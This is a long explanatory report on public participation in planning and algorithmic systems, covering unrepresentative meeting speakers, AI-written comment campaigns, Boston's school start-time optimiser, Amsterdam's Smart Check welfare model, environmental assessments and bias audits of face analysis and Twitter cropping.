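Most planning offices already hear from residents at public meetings, but the people who speak there are often unrepresentative of residents as a whole. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2018), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied people who spoke about housing at planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston. They matched most of about 3,100 speakers to voter records. On average, speakers were eight years older than voters in general, and they were more likely to be male, longtime residents and homeowners. They overwhelmingly opposed new housing, far more than the general public did.

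Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, used AI to transcribe more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities and identify who spoke. They found that about one in a thousand registered voters speaks at a meeting in a given year.

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 48% | 53% |
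| White, non-Hispanic | 62% | 46% |
| Homeowners | 74% | 70% |

Repeat speakers also do much of the talking. About a quarter of the speakers whom Martin and Venugopal could identify had spoken at more than one meeting, and they made 62% of all appearances. Meetings that dealt more with land use drew larger crowds. Unlike the Boston speakers, Californians who commented on land use leaned slightly in favour of development, but the count includes developers and their representatives, so ordinary residents may have been less supportive.

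An unrepresentative audience can still find factual errors. One person with a tape measure can show that a model missed a kerb, and a retired homeowner who has the time may be the most likely to check. The mix of people matters much more when the dispute is about goals. If the housing association asks people at a meeting to choose between more homes and more sun, the neighbours who would lose the sun will probably come. Families on the waiting list are probably less likely to, because they don't know yet which of them would get the homes, and many may live in another part of the city.

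*Still Muted* (Einstein and colleagues, 2023) examined online meetings held during the pandemic. The speakers were about as unrepresentative as those who had attended in person, and just as opposed to new housing, even though people could now take part without travelling or paying for childcare.

Many Californian cities later stopped taking comments by phone or video, at different times, so Martin and Venugopal could compare cities that had stopped with cities that hadn't yet. They estimated that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers by about 1.8 per meeting, compared with around 16 per meeting before the pandemic, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). They found no clear change in speakers' average age, sex, race or party.

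Opposite effects in different cities may cancel out in the average. After remote access ended, the average age of speakers fell by 3.6 years in cities where speakers had been older and rose by about 5.9 years in cities where they had been younger, although the evidence for the rise is weaker. Perhaps older people with limited mobility dropped out in some cities and parents with young children in others. A video link helps a wheelchair user who can't reach the council chamber, even if it doesn't change the average.

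Organisers can also recruit participants directly. For a workshop in Montréal described in *WeDesign*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) approached more than 100 community and civic organisations. Fourteen residents took part, including wheelchair users, older people, and members of racial and religious minorities. The group was small but far more varied than those at most council meetings. The other 15 people in the room were computer scientists, architects, planners and note-takers.

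### What discussion changed in Montréal

Even a well-chosen group will disagree, and organisers have to decide how to handle that. Street Review, the Montréal project that scores streets from photographs, grew out of two small studies that Mushkani describes in his thesis. In one, the 12 raters mentioned earlier judged accessibility, beauty and practicality as well as inclusivity, so that he could compare established residents with newcomers. In the other, 28 residents gave interviews, then rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups.

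Discussion brought people closer together on some criteria but not others. Understandably, they disagreed more about inclusivity than about visible qualities. Two people can look again at a picture of a street and agree that the pavement is narrow, but if one of them has been harassed there, a second look won't bring their inclusivity ratings together.

Convergence in ratings after a discussion isn't always a good sign. People may change their ratings because they have learned something, or because an architect at the table sounded sure of himself. Asking everyone to rate the streets privately before and after the discussion, and to give a reason for any change, would help to distinguish learning from deference.

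Mushkani wants cities to document the disagreements that remain instead of treating them as errors in the data. This matters especially for Street Review because its model predicts how different social groups would rate streets across the city. If three of the 12 raters were over 65, a map of how older people see Montréal would depend on those three people, however many photographs the model had scored. The map could still be useful for choosing places to visit with a larger group.

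### Comments that AI wrote, or may have written

Asking for written comments is cheaper than running workshops, but it has become harder to tell who sent them. The clearest recent examples of this problem come from air-quality rules and permits rather than automated design systems, though planning offices collect comments in much the same way.

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality in the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, whereas a typical item draws fewer than ten. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for writing such letters, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that staff asked about 175 of the apparent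 senders whether they had written, and that three of the five who replied said they hadn't.

Three out of five is alarming, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. The consultant behind the campaign says it made it easy for people to raise real worries about cost. The board had other reasons to hesitate, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue and the many opponents among the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting. The emails may have influenced the close vote, but nobody can show that they decided it.

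A similar case followed near San Francisco, where staff at the regional air district recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year after receiving letters that looked like local opposition. A software company that uses AI, paid by a business group, had sent at least 85 of the letters, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026).

People can also flood a consultation without AI. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on an air permit for a data centre (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*). About 60% contained the same supportive form letter, and several residents and officials said somebody had used their names without permission. Another 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from 17 internet addresses. Torrez did not say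 that AI wrote any of the comments, or who was responsible.

He asked the state to keep the internet addresses and submission times, mark the suspicious comments as unverified, and consider reopening the comment period if it can't verify them. In effect, he wants an audit trail for public comments. The state had already changed its comment portal in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

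A comment written with AI's help can still be genuine. AI may finally allow someone who speaks little English, or finds writing painful, to explain what is wrong with their street. It would be fairer to judge a comment by whether that person approved it than by whether they typed it. As introduced in February 2026, California's SB 1159 would have let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Such a law could exclude people who use AI to express their views unless it distinguishes their comments from those an AI submits on its own.

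Even when people use a language model honestly to write a comment, it can leave out their own concerns. *DOCKET* (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, then asked language models how particular rules should change. The models' answers mostly matched the arguments of government and industry commenters, and rarely those of individuals, advocates or labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't help. If the wheelchair user asks for "a comment on the street plan", she may get a fluent letter about budgets and traffic flow. She would do better to give the model her own facts first, starting with the height of the kerb.

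Measures to limit unwanted submissions can also exclude people with legitimate ones. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental records. A resident might make this kind of request to see an optimiser's weights. In April the office stopped accepting appeals by email because of long, inaccurate submissions written with AI, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People can now appeal only through its website or by post. One official had said that staff risked missing the main point of a very long appeal. Another worried that some people would struggle with the web form.

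A ballot is the strictest check on who takes part, since each voter is registered and votes once. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, notes that US voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in November and chose to limit development in 40. But he doesn't recommend planning by ballot, because a yes-or-no vote can't settle details such as noise limits. Such a vote would also be a poor way to choose the position of a bus stop.

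Collective recourse handles volume better than an inbox does. With τ at 10, 20,000 reporters count for less than 1% more than 50. However, a campaign could invent 20 people with a convincing mix of ages and neighbourhoods, and their complaint would score higher than one from 200 real people with a low r. Mushkani suggests limiting how fast reports can arrive, removing duplicates and checking the evidence. The city would also need to know that the reporters exist. A tenants' group or disability organisation could vouch for its members without giving the city their names.

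### Pay and fatigue

Residents may lose wages or pay a babysitter to attend a meeting that officials attend as part of their job. The WeDesign workshop paid its residents an honorarium, used wheelchair-accessible venues and provided facilitators who spoke French and English. Participants spent about half an hour discussing ideas and three hours writing prompts. A sample entry in the Participation Ledger lists an honorarium of 50 Canadian dollars, which would be about $14 an hour before travel for a session as long as WeDesign's.

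If a resident's test catches a fault in three new versions of the software, the vendor benefits each time, but a resident who received a single payment gets nothing more. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* therefore proposes credits that an organisation could exchange for money whenever somebody's contribution proves useful again. People might write large numbers of poor tests to earn credits, so the proposal includes caps, quality checks and a rule that a test must stay in use for several releases before it earns anything. The organisation should also pay for tests that the software passes, because otherwise contributors would earn more by writing tests they expect it to fail.

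Payment can also pressure people. Someone who needs the $50 may agree to let a company reuse her words for any purpose. Organisers could avoid this by paying everyone the same amount for attending and asking about reuse separately.

Paying reviewers doesn't prevent fatigue. Every project in a city may want a wheelchair user on its panel, and the same three people may get every invitation. The work can also be tiring, as the LIVS team found. Rotating juries spread the work, but members leave just as they have learned what to ask, so it would help to replace only a third of them at a time. Reusing tests would save more effort. If residents have already written a good test for wheelchair paths on the promenade, the city could run it on images of the next plaza before asking anyone to come in.

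### Keeping contributors safe

A ledger that records participation more completely also reveals more about the participants. The sample entry calls its contributor "P12", but a pseudonym gives little protection in a small workshop. At least two of the 14 residents at WeDesign had impaired mobility. If only two did, anyone who attended could narrow the source of a complaint about wheelchair paths to those two people. A participant whose landlord owns the system may reasonably prefer to say nothing.

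Mushkani recognises that an organisation could use the ledger to watch people or punish dissent. His remedies include crediting a group instead of a person, storing sensitive text outside the ledger, and letting auditors see that text only under controlled conditions. A steward organisation could also sign on behalf of its members. The landlord would then know that the disability group had complained, but not which tenant had raised the issue.

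These protections make checking harder. An auditor who can't see the names has to trust the steward that 20 reporters are 20 different people. People may also change their minds about taking part, but removing all trace of a contribution conflicts with a log designed to make deletion visible. The city could delete a participant's words and keep the test they inspired, but the participant might object to that as well. The city should tell participants what will remain before they agree to take part.

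### When the plan is already settled

An organisation can pay participants well and protect their privacy but still ignore what they say. In the Californian meetings that Martin and Venugopal studied, about 1% of council votes failed and 87% were unanimous. Many of these items were probably routine, but the figures are also consistent with staff and councillors settling most questions before the public speaks. If that is what happens, better representation at the meeting would come too late to affect most of the decisions.

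Mushkani and colleagues told the WeDesign participants that their images were conceptual and not binding, which was honest, and reasonable for a research workshop. A developer who later cited the participants' roughly 440 prompts as proof that residents had designed the square would be misleading people.

A ledger might make this kind of misuse easier. The housing association could link comments from 30 residents to the colour of the benches, even though residents never had the chance to discuss the height of the blocks. The record would accurately show 30 contributions and a change. Mushkani warns that organisations may focus on filling in the fields instead of sharing power, and he wants independent reviewers to judge the quality of participation as well as the completeness of the record.

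A plan that looks settled can still be rejected after residents object. Officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a proposed data centre on the list of items that commissioners approve quickly, without debate. Sanchez recounts that residents objected and asked for "the real information". In July, the commissioners rejected the project 5–1 after a meeting of more than 12 hours.

Before the first meeting, a housing association could publish which decisions are still open, who can change each one and by what date, so that residents don't have to guess. For example, the number of homes and the position of the blocks might be open until May, while the access road is fixed. A neighbour who cares only about the access road could then skip the meeting and write to her councillor instead. After the meeting, the association could publish the requests it refused, with its reasons.

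## Whether public review changed official projects: Boston, Amsterdam and environmental assessments

Objections ended the data centre project in Palm Beach County, but officials can also respond to residents less drastically. They can change a detail, such as the colour of a bench or one variable in a model, or change the plan itself, for instance by moving a road. A consultation report may describe any of these responses as listening to the public, although a small change won't satisfy a resident who wanted the road moved. Officials may also have had other reasons for the change, so judging whether public review caused it requires looking at the order of events as well as the outcome.

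### What Boston asked its optimiser to do

Boston's school timetable is one of the few cases in which a whole city reacted to an optimiser's design. *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a Boston Public Schools presentation to the committee that governs the city's schools, set out several reasons for changing start times. Sleep research favoured later starts for high schools, some younger pupils weren't getting out until 4:10 pm, and the existing timetable made the buses expensive.

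Buses were the main obstacle to changing school start times, because one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. Suppose a district has 300 bus runs. If a third of the schools start at 7:30, a third at 8:30 and a third at 9:30, 100 buses can do all the runs. If every school starts at 8:30, the district needs 300 buses. A later start for high schools therefore pushes other schools into the early slot unless the district pays for more buses. Few parents understood this before the district commissioned the algorithm, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018).

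The district held an open competition for a better system, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it. The team's software could first calculate how many buses any set of start times would require, and the team then extended it to search for a good timetable. Joi Ito's *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* lists the aims: later starts for high schools, getting young children home before dark, priority for special education programmes, a fairer distribution of good start times, and a budget that stayed the same or shrank. The law professor Ellen Goodman writes in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* that the software dealt with about 10¹²⁰ possible timetables in half an hour; planning had previously taken weeks.

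Ito notes that the team could also have added constraints to prevent extreme results, such as a school day that ended at 1:30 pm. A limit on how far any school's start time could move would have been just as easy to specify. It would have ruled out some of the cheapest and fairest timetables, so someone would have had to decide whether the limit was worth losing them.

The chosen timetable changed the start times of 105 of the 125 schools, or 84%. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15.

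### Seventeen meetings about goals

Goodman reports that the district's consultation reached about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff through 17 community meetings and other outreach. The district's presentation shows how that total was made up: a little over 300 people came to the 17 events, 6,365 parents and 2,102 members of staff answered a survey, and 1,660 people used an online form. The presentation's headline figure was 20,000, which appears to include more than 10,000 website views.

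So most of the 10,000 had answered questions without discussing anything. The survey asked parents to rate start times between 7:00 and 9:30 on a scale from 1 to 7. But Patrick Banfield, whose son's school was to move from 9:30 to 7:15, told the Mission Hill Gazette (*BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*) that parents there recalled only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. A parent whose child starts at 9:30 might well say yes to that while thinking of 8:30. Even a parent who gave 7:15 the lowest score would not have known that her school might get it.

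The district had also concluded from the survey that it could not please everyone. Among the 76 parents who replied at one large elementary school, each start time had at least one parent who liked it and at least one who disliked it. Almost any question put to 76 people would produce that much disagreement, and it doesn't show that 7:15 and 8:30 were equally unpopular. The presentation nevertheless quoted a parent who wanted to take parental preference "largely off the table".

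Consulting people about goals had a more basic weakness. A parent could easily support later start times for high schools, earlier finishes for young children and lower costs, but she could not work out from those goals that her own child would start at 7:15, because that depended on the times of the other 124 schools. She could find out only from the finished timetable, which she saw in December 2017, after the School Committee had approved the policy and nine months before the change was due.

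Families then discovered consequences that none of the goals covered. Some would have had children on three different bus schedules. Jane Miller had chosen her three children's school partly for its late start, because their father worked nights and saw them in the morning. Early-afternoon dismissal would also have meant paying for more childcare. One of the affected schools charged $325 a month per child for after-school care five days a week, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). For two children that is $650, nearly a third of the $2,100 monthly income that the article gives for a family of four at the poverty line.

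Miller started a petition that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. About 80 people testified against the timetable at a School Committee meeting, where parents held signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked for a delay. On 22 December, 16 days after the committee's vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times. He wrote that they had disrupted families' schedules more than the district intended.

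The protest plainly caused the withdrawal, since Chang cited the feedback and nothing else had changed in those 16 days. The earlier official consultation changed only details of the plan. Goodman reports that the MIT team adjusted its work in response to comments, but doesn't specify which comment led to which adjustment. Boston did not get a revised plan, such as a timetable that kept the later high school start times and moved no young child's start time by more than an hour.

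### Who objected, and what counted as fair

The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the School Committee meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. The researchers later showed Ito a photograph of protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. Ito had co-signed a newspaper article against the timetable, but after meeting the researchers he came to see the protest partly as an effort by families with good start times to keep them.

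The district's equity analysis supports that reading. Under the old timetable, white pupils were the only group whose most common start time was between 8 and 9 am, the most desirable hour, and only 39% of them started then. Under the new timetable, about 54% of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group would have started in that hour.

But the Boston branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and two other organisations opposed the plan on behalf of families it was supposed to help. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they pointed out that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8 or after 9. These figures don't contradict the district's 54%, which covers pupils of all ages. Suppose 60% of pupils are in elementary school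 and a third of them start between 8 and 9, while 85% of older pupils do. The overall share is then:

0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.54

An average across all ages can therefore look good while most young children have an unpopular start time.

The organisations also rejected the measure itself because equal shares of each start time could still cause unequal harm. They argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so the same early dismissal would hurt them more. A hospital cleaner, for example, can't work from home after 1:55 pm, as an office worker may be able to. The district had published its analysis and stated what it compared, which gave critics something specific to dispute. QUEST, a Boston parents' group, linked to the same analysis in *BPS's Office of Equity statement on start times* and asked whether sharing out hardship fairly makes a plan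 good.

High school students were meant to gain most from the change, but some of them objected too. A youth programme surveyed about three dozen students and all opposed it, according to the advocacy group Citizens for Public Schools (2018). A later finish could stop them from collecting younger siblings or getting to jobs. The district reported meeting more than 100 students, so the advocacy group's complaint that nobody had asked them is too strong. But the three students on the district's working group all attended Boston Latin School or Boston Latin Academy, which select pupils by academic results. Those three may have been less likely than others to need an afternoon job.

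After the withdrawal, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee repeated their support for later high school start times in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*. They wanted a schedule that took account of students' jobs, activities and family duties. The district instead dropped the project, giving up the more even spread of start times and savings of up to $15 million.

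The district kept the bus routes that the same team had designed. The redesign eliminated close to 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* records that the district had already used the software to cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, so the routes were not a compromise that emerged from the protest. The saving is hard to pin down because enrolment and needs changed at the same time, and a new superintendent was still worried about late buses in 2019, according to MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools*. The new routes, which changed the streets a bus took but not a child's school or arrival time, drew far less opposition than the start times did.

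### Would a preview have saved the timetable?

Ito thinks people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall. In 2018 the Boston Globe published a simulation that let readers trade off cost, parents' preferences and students' health. He argues that the simulation would have been extremely useful at the start. Families would have seen that starting high schools later without adding buses meant 7:15 starts for other schools, and could have debated that trade-off before the vote.

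Goodman takes this view seriously but also considers the possibility that too many families would have found the change unacceptable however well anyone explained it. In that case, a preview would only have made the protest happen sooner. A father who works nights, for example, would lose his mornings with his children whether or not he had used a simulation. Ito himself doubts that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily.

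An earlier protest could still have been useful. If 8,000 people had objected to a draft in September, the team could have rerun the software with a limit on how far each school's start time moved, and the district could have compared the results. Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity, so the choice would have remained political. She also criticises the district because its competition asked only for a timetable, not for a tool that would show families how changing their own school's time would affect everyone else. Without such a tool, parents could only accept the whole timetable or fight it.

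San Francisco is a partial test case. Two members of the MIT team, Delarue and Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on the city's school start times. Their software let people explore thousands of near-optimal timetables, similar to the alternatives energy planners generate, and see how each affected costs and existing routines. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. In a 2022 survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff, a majority approved of the change, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

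It is less clear who used the tool to explore the alternatives. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for this kind of problem, lists parents, principals, administrators and transport staff as users. INFORMS, the professional association whose journal published the San Francisco study, refers to "district leaders" and decision makers, and the study's summary refers to policymakers. If parents seldom used the tool, the San Francisco case is evidence that officials choose better timetables when they can see the alternatives, but only weak evidence that residents accept a loss after previewing it.

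The timetables also differed. The three standard start times in *Let's Have a Conversation* are 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, so San Francisco's earliest pupils started 35 minutes later than Boston's would have. That alone might explain much of the calmer reaction in San Francisco. *Let's Have a Conversation* states that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, but the comparison can't separate the effect of exclusion from that of earlier start times.

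### A panel advises Amsterdam to stop

In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials took a model called Smart Check to a standing panel of affected people about a year and a half before using it on real cases, and the panel told them to stop. Smart Check screened applications for welfare benefits and flagged those that an investigator should examine more closely. It was not a design tool, but the case is useful here because the city published an unusual amount about what the panel said and what happened afterwards.

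Investigators could ask even applicants who had done nothing wrong for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes. Under the existing system, caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants for investigation, and more than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped that software would flag fewer people and find more of the real errors.

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff explained the model's purpose, data and variables to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected that variables such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch a small number of irregularities, and that such systems lacked democratic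 control. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by journalists from three outlets, quotes the council's letter as calling the experiment "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city could resolve the complaint about age by removing that variable, but only cancelling the project would resolve the complaint that it should not score 1,000 people to find 30. It dropped age and some other variables, took extra care over personal data, and continued with the project, even though the advice had rejected the plan.

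Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have approved Smart Check, and thought its members were afraid of another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, because a national algorithm had helped produce false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government had resigned over the affair in 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, agreed with him on one point, that the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start.

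### Two accounts of what the tests found

The revised model used 15 variables, none of them nationality or gender. In May 2022, the city tested it on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Removing sensitive variables did not prevent this, because other facts about a person, such as previous benefits or number of addresses, can be linked to nationality.

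Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model and designed its own tests, which the city ran on the confidential data. The results for the original model depended heavily on the definition of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
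| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Unless both groups have the same real rate of problems, closing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but like the district's measure of equity in Boston, it is a value judgment made by officials.

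To close the gap, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applicants whose cases had merited investigation, it gave those with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. It did the opposite among applicants whose cases had not merited investigation. On the old applications, the gap by nationality mostly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

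The city then used the model on live applications in mid-2023. It reported that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer people wrongly flagged, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse, however, found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It also found that investigations had increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem had barely changed.

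The two statements about bias may be compatible. A gap in a pilot of a few months could be partly due to chance, and a cautious official might well call it inconclusive. The statements about performance are harder to reconcile, and Lighthouse's is better supported. It published its code and the underlying totals, and has a plausible explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, compared with the 7% that caseworkers flagged in practice, so the model probably overestimated the number of problems and had too low a threshold. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

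Lighthouse's figures also have a weakness, because they came from the city, which couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results when it reran them. No one could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced them at that stage.

The public record is less helpful than either account. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch national register, marks the tool as out of use. But it still claims that the model selects cases better than caseworkers and treats groups more equally than they do on almost all sensitive characteristics. Those claims predate the pilot. The entry was last changed in September 2025, but welfare applicants still can't learn from it how the pilot went.

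### Who stopped Smart Check?

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because he could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council held a technical session on the evaluation in March 2024 and on 17 April agreed with his decision.

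Amsterdam had already abolished the Participation Council in January. Its notice in the official gazette, which doesn't mention Smart Check, gave the reason that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). A new arrangement would follow, and until then the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

The city says that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development and that the councillors' concerns reflected the panel's. The first claim is fair, since officials and journalists agree that the panel's advice led the city to drop variables. The second doesn't show that the panel influenced the councillors, who would probably have raised discrimination anyway after a national scandal about it in welfare.

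The pilot's poor results look like the main cause of the cancellation, and de Zwart's advice seems to have made it easier to justify. The city had already gone ahead for 20 months against the panel's advice, so it would probably have continued if the pilot had gone well. Even if the panel had never met, the city would probably have stopped after the same results, because the team knew from its first tests that it would lose the project if it couldn't correct the bias. The panel may have helped indirectly by making avoiding discrimination a condition of the project, but the published accounts don't link that condition to the panel.

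That is a modest effect for a panel that reached the right practical conclusion so early. The city could have answered the panel's strongest argument, about proportion, without a pilot, because it already had the 3% figure in March 2022. Instead, it acted as if better testing might settle the question, and real applicants went through the pilot before it stopped.

### What comments do to environmental assessments

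Boston and Amsterdam are only two cases, and they are well known partly because both projects collapsed. Environmental assessments offer a larger sample, although they concern roads, mines, forests and pipelines rather than software. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US federal agencies must assess major projects before approving them. For the largest projects, an agency has traditionally published a draft environmental impact statement, invited comments, and answered them in a final version.

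This procedure avoids the main fault in Boston's consultation because the draft describes the expected consequences of a particular project and compares alternatives, including doing nothing. Someone who lives beside the proposed road can see from the draft that the road would cross her stream, without having to infer it from a list of goals.

Ashley Stava and colleagues examined 108 such assessments in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment on United States federal environmental decisions under NEPA* (2025). They found that agencies had made substantive changes in response to comments in 62%, or about 67, of them. If the 108 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, so comments would still have led to substantive changes in more than half of all such assessments.

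The figure is higher than a cynic would expect, but a single percentage can't distinguish a minor change, such as adding a culvert for fish, from a major one, such as rerouting the road. A project's opponents may regard a minor change as a defeat. An agency that has spent years preparing a project has strong reasons to prefer a minor change to cancellation.

The study also has no comparison group of similar projects without public comment. Agencies sometimes revise a draft because their own engineers find a mistake, and officials who have to publish answers to comments have an incentive to credit the public with changes they would have made anyway. They might even leave an easy concession out of the draft so that they can grant it later. But counting only changes made after the draft misses any that an agency made earlier because it expected objections. The 62% could therefore overstate or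 understate the public's influence, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

Commenters don't all have the same influence either. Residents comment, but so do companies, states and other federal agencies, and a letter from a regulator with its own experts may count for more than a hundred from neighbours. A researcher would have to trace each change to the comment that prompted it to learn what a resident's letter achieves. Agencies' published answers make this possible, though laborious. Boston's presentation sorted parents' remarks into themes and quoted a few, but didn't record what the district had done about each one.

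The procedure has since become weaker. In 2025 the White House withdrew the common regulations governing these assessments, and several agencies then made the public draft optional. Where an agency invites comments only when it announces a project, residents again comment before anyone has worked out the consequences.

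## What followed audits by users, workers and outside researchers, and audits required by law

An audit involves less guesswork than commenting on a plan, because it tests a system that already exists. But an auditor who finds a fault usually can't order anyone to fix it, so it is more useful to ask what the owner did next. The best-documented audits concern face analysis, photographs on social media, student grants, taxi apps and hiring, and none of them tested a design tool.

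### Face analysis at named and unnamed companies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face in a photograph belongs to a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold the programs to software developers, so Buolamwini and Gebru could test them without inside access. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, because existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned faces. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's was wrong about 34.7% of them, while no program was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

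The researchers sent the result to the companies in December 2017 and gave them time to respond before naming them publicly in February 2018, much as security experts do with a software flaw. The New York Times covered the story. IBM released a new version 66 days after the first notice, and the other two companies took about six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added the companies Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

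| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Few studies of audits have even this much to compare. The named companies took the same test twice, and nobody had given them the photographs in between, so they couldn't train their programs on the answers. The results for the unnamed companies help to answer the objection that the whole industry was improving anyway. If every company had improved by at least as much as IBM, about 17.7 percentage points, Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women would have been about 49% or higher in 2017, roughly what random guessing would produce. Such a high error rate is possible, but it makes a general improvement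 an unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

The comparison still falls short of an experiment. It covers only five companies, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. The researchers chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the first audit, so the selection wasn't random. Kairos knew about the problem and still had an error rate of 22.5%. That fits the idea that being named in an audit matters more than being informed of the problem, but one small company can't establish it.

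Reducing errors also didn't settle whether anyone should use the software. In June 2020, IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of it to the police. The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but the immediate trigger was the protests over George Floyd's murder. Similarly, a vendor could train an image generator to draw ramps without settling whether a council should use it to plan streets.

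### Twitter users and a cropped photograph

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically with a model that predicted where people would look first. In September 2020, users noticed that the crops often seemed to favor white faces. They tested this by posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other. In one widely shared example, with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, the preview showed McConnell.

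Anyone with an account could run this test, but people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. The researcher Vinay Prabhu tried 92 pairs of faces, and the crop kept the Black face 52 times and the white face 40 times, a split that could easily be due to chance. Twitter replied that it had tested the model before launch and found no bias, though it had not published those tests.

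The company then ran a larger test and published the results in May 2021. The crop favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. The users were right about the direction, although their examples made the effect look much bigger. That month, Twitter also began showing ordinary photographs in full on phones. It concluded that people, rather than an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture.

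Twitter also published the model's code, and in August offered prizes to outsiders who found other problems with the model. The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them slightly. Making a face slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned tended to raise its score. Users could not have shown this as clearly by posting photographs, because two real people differ in too many ways.

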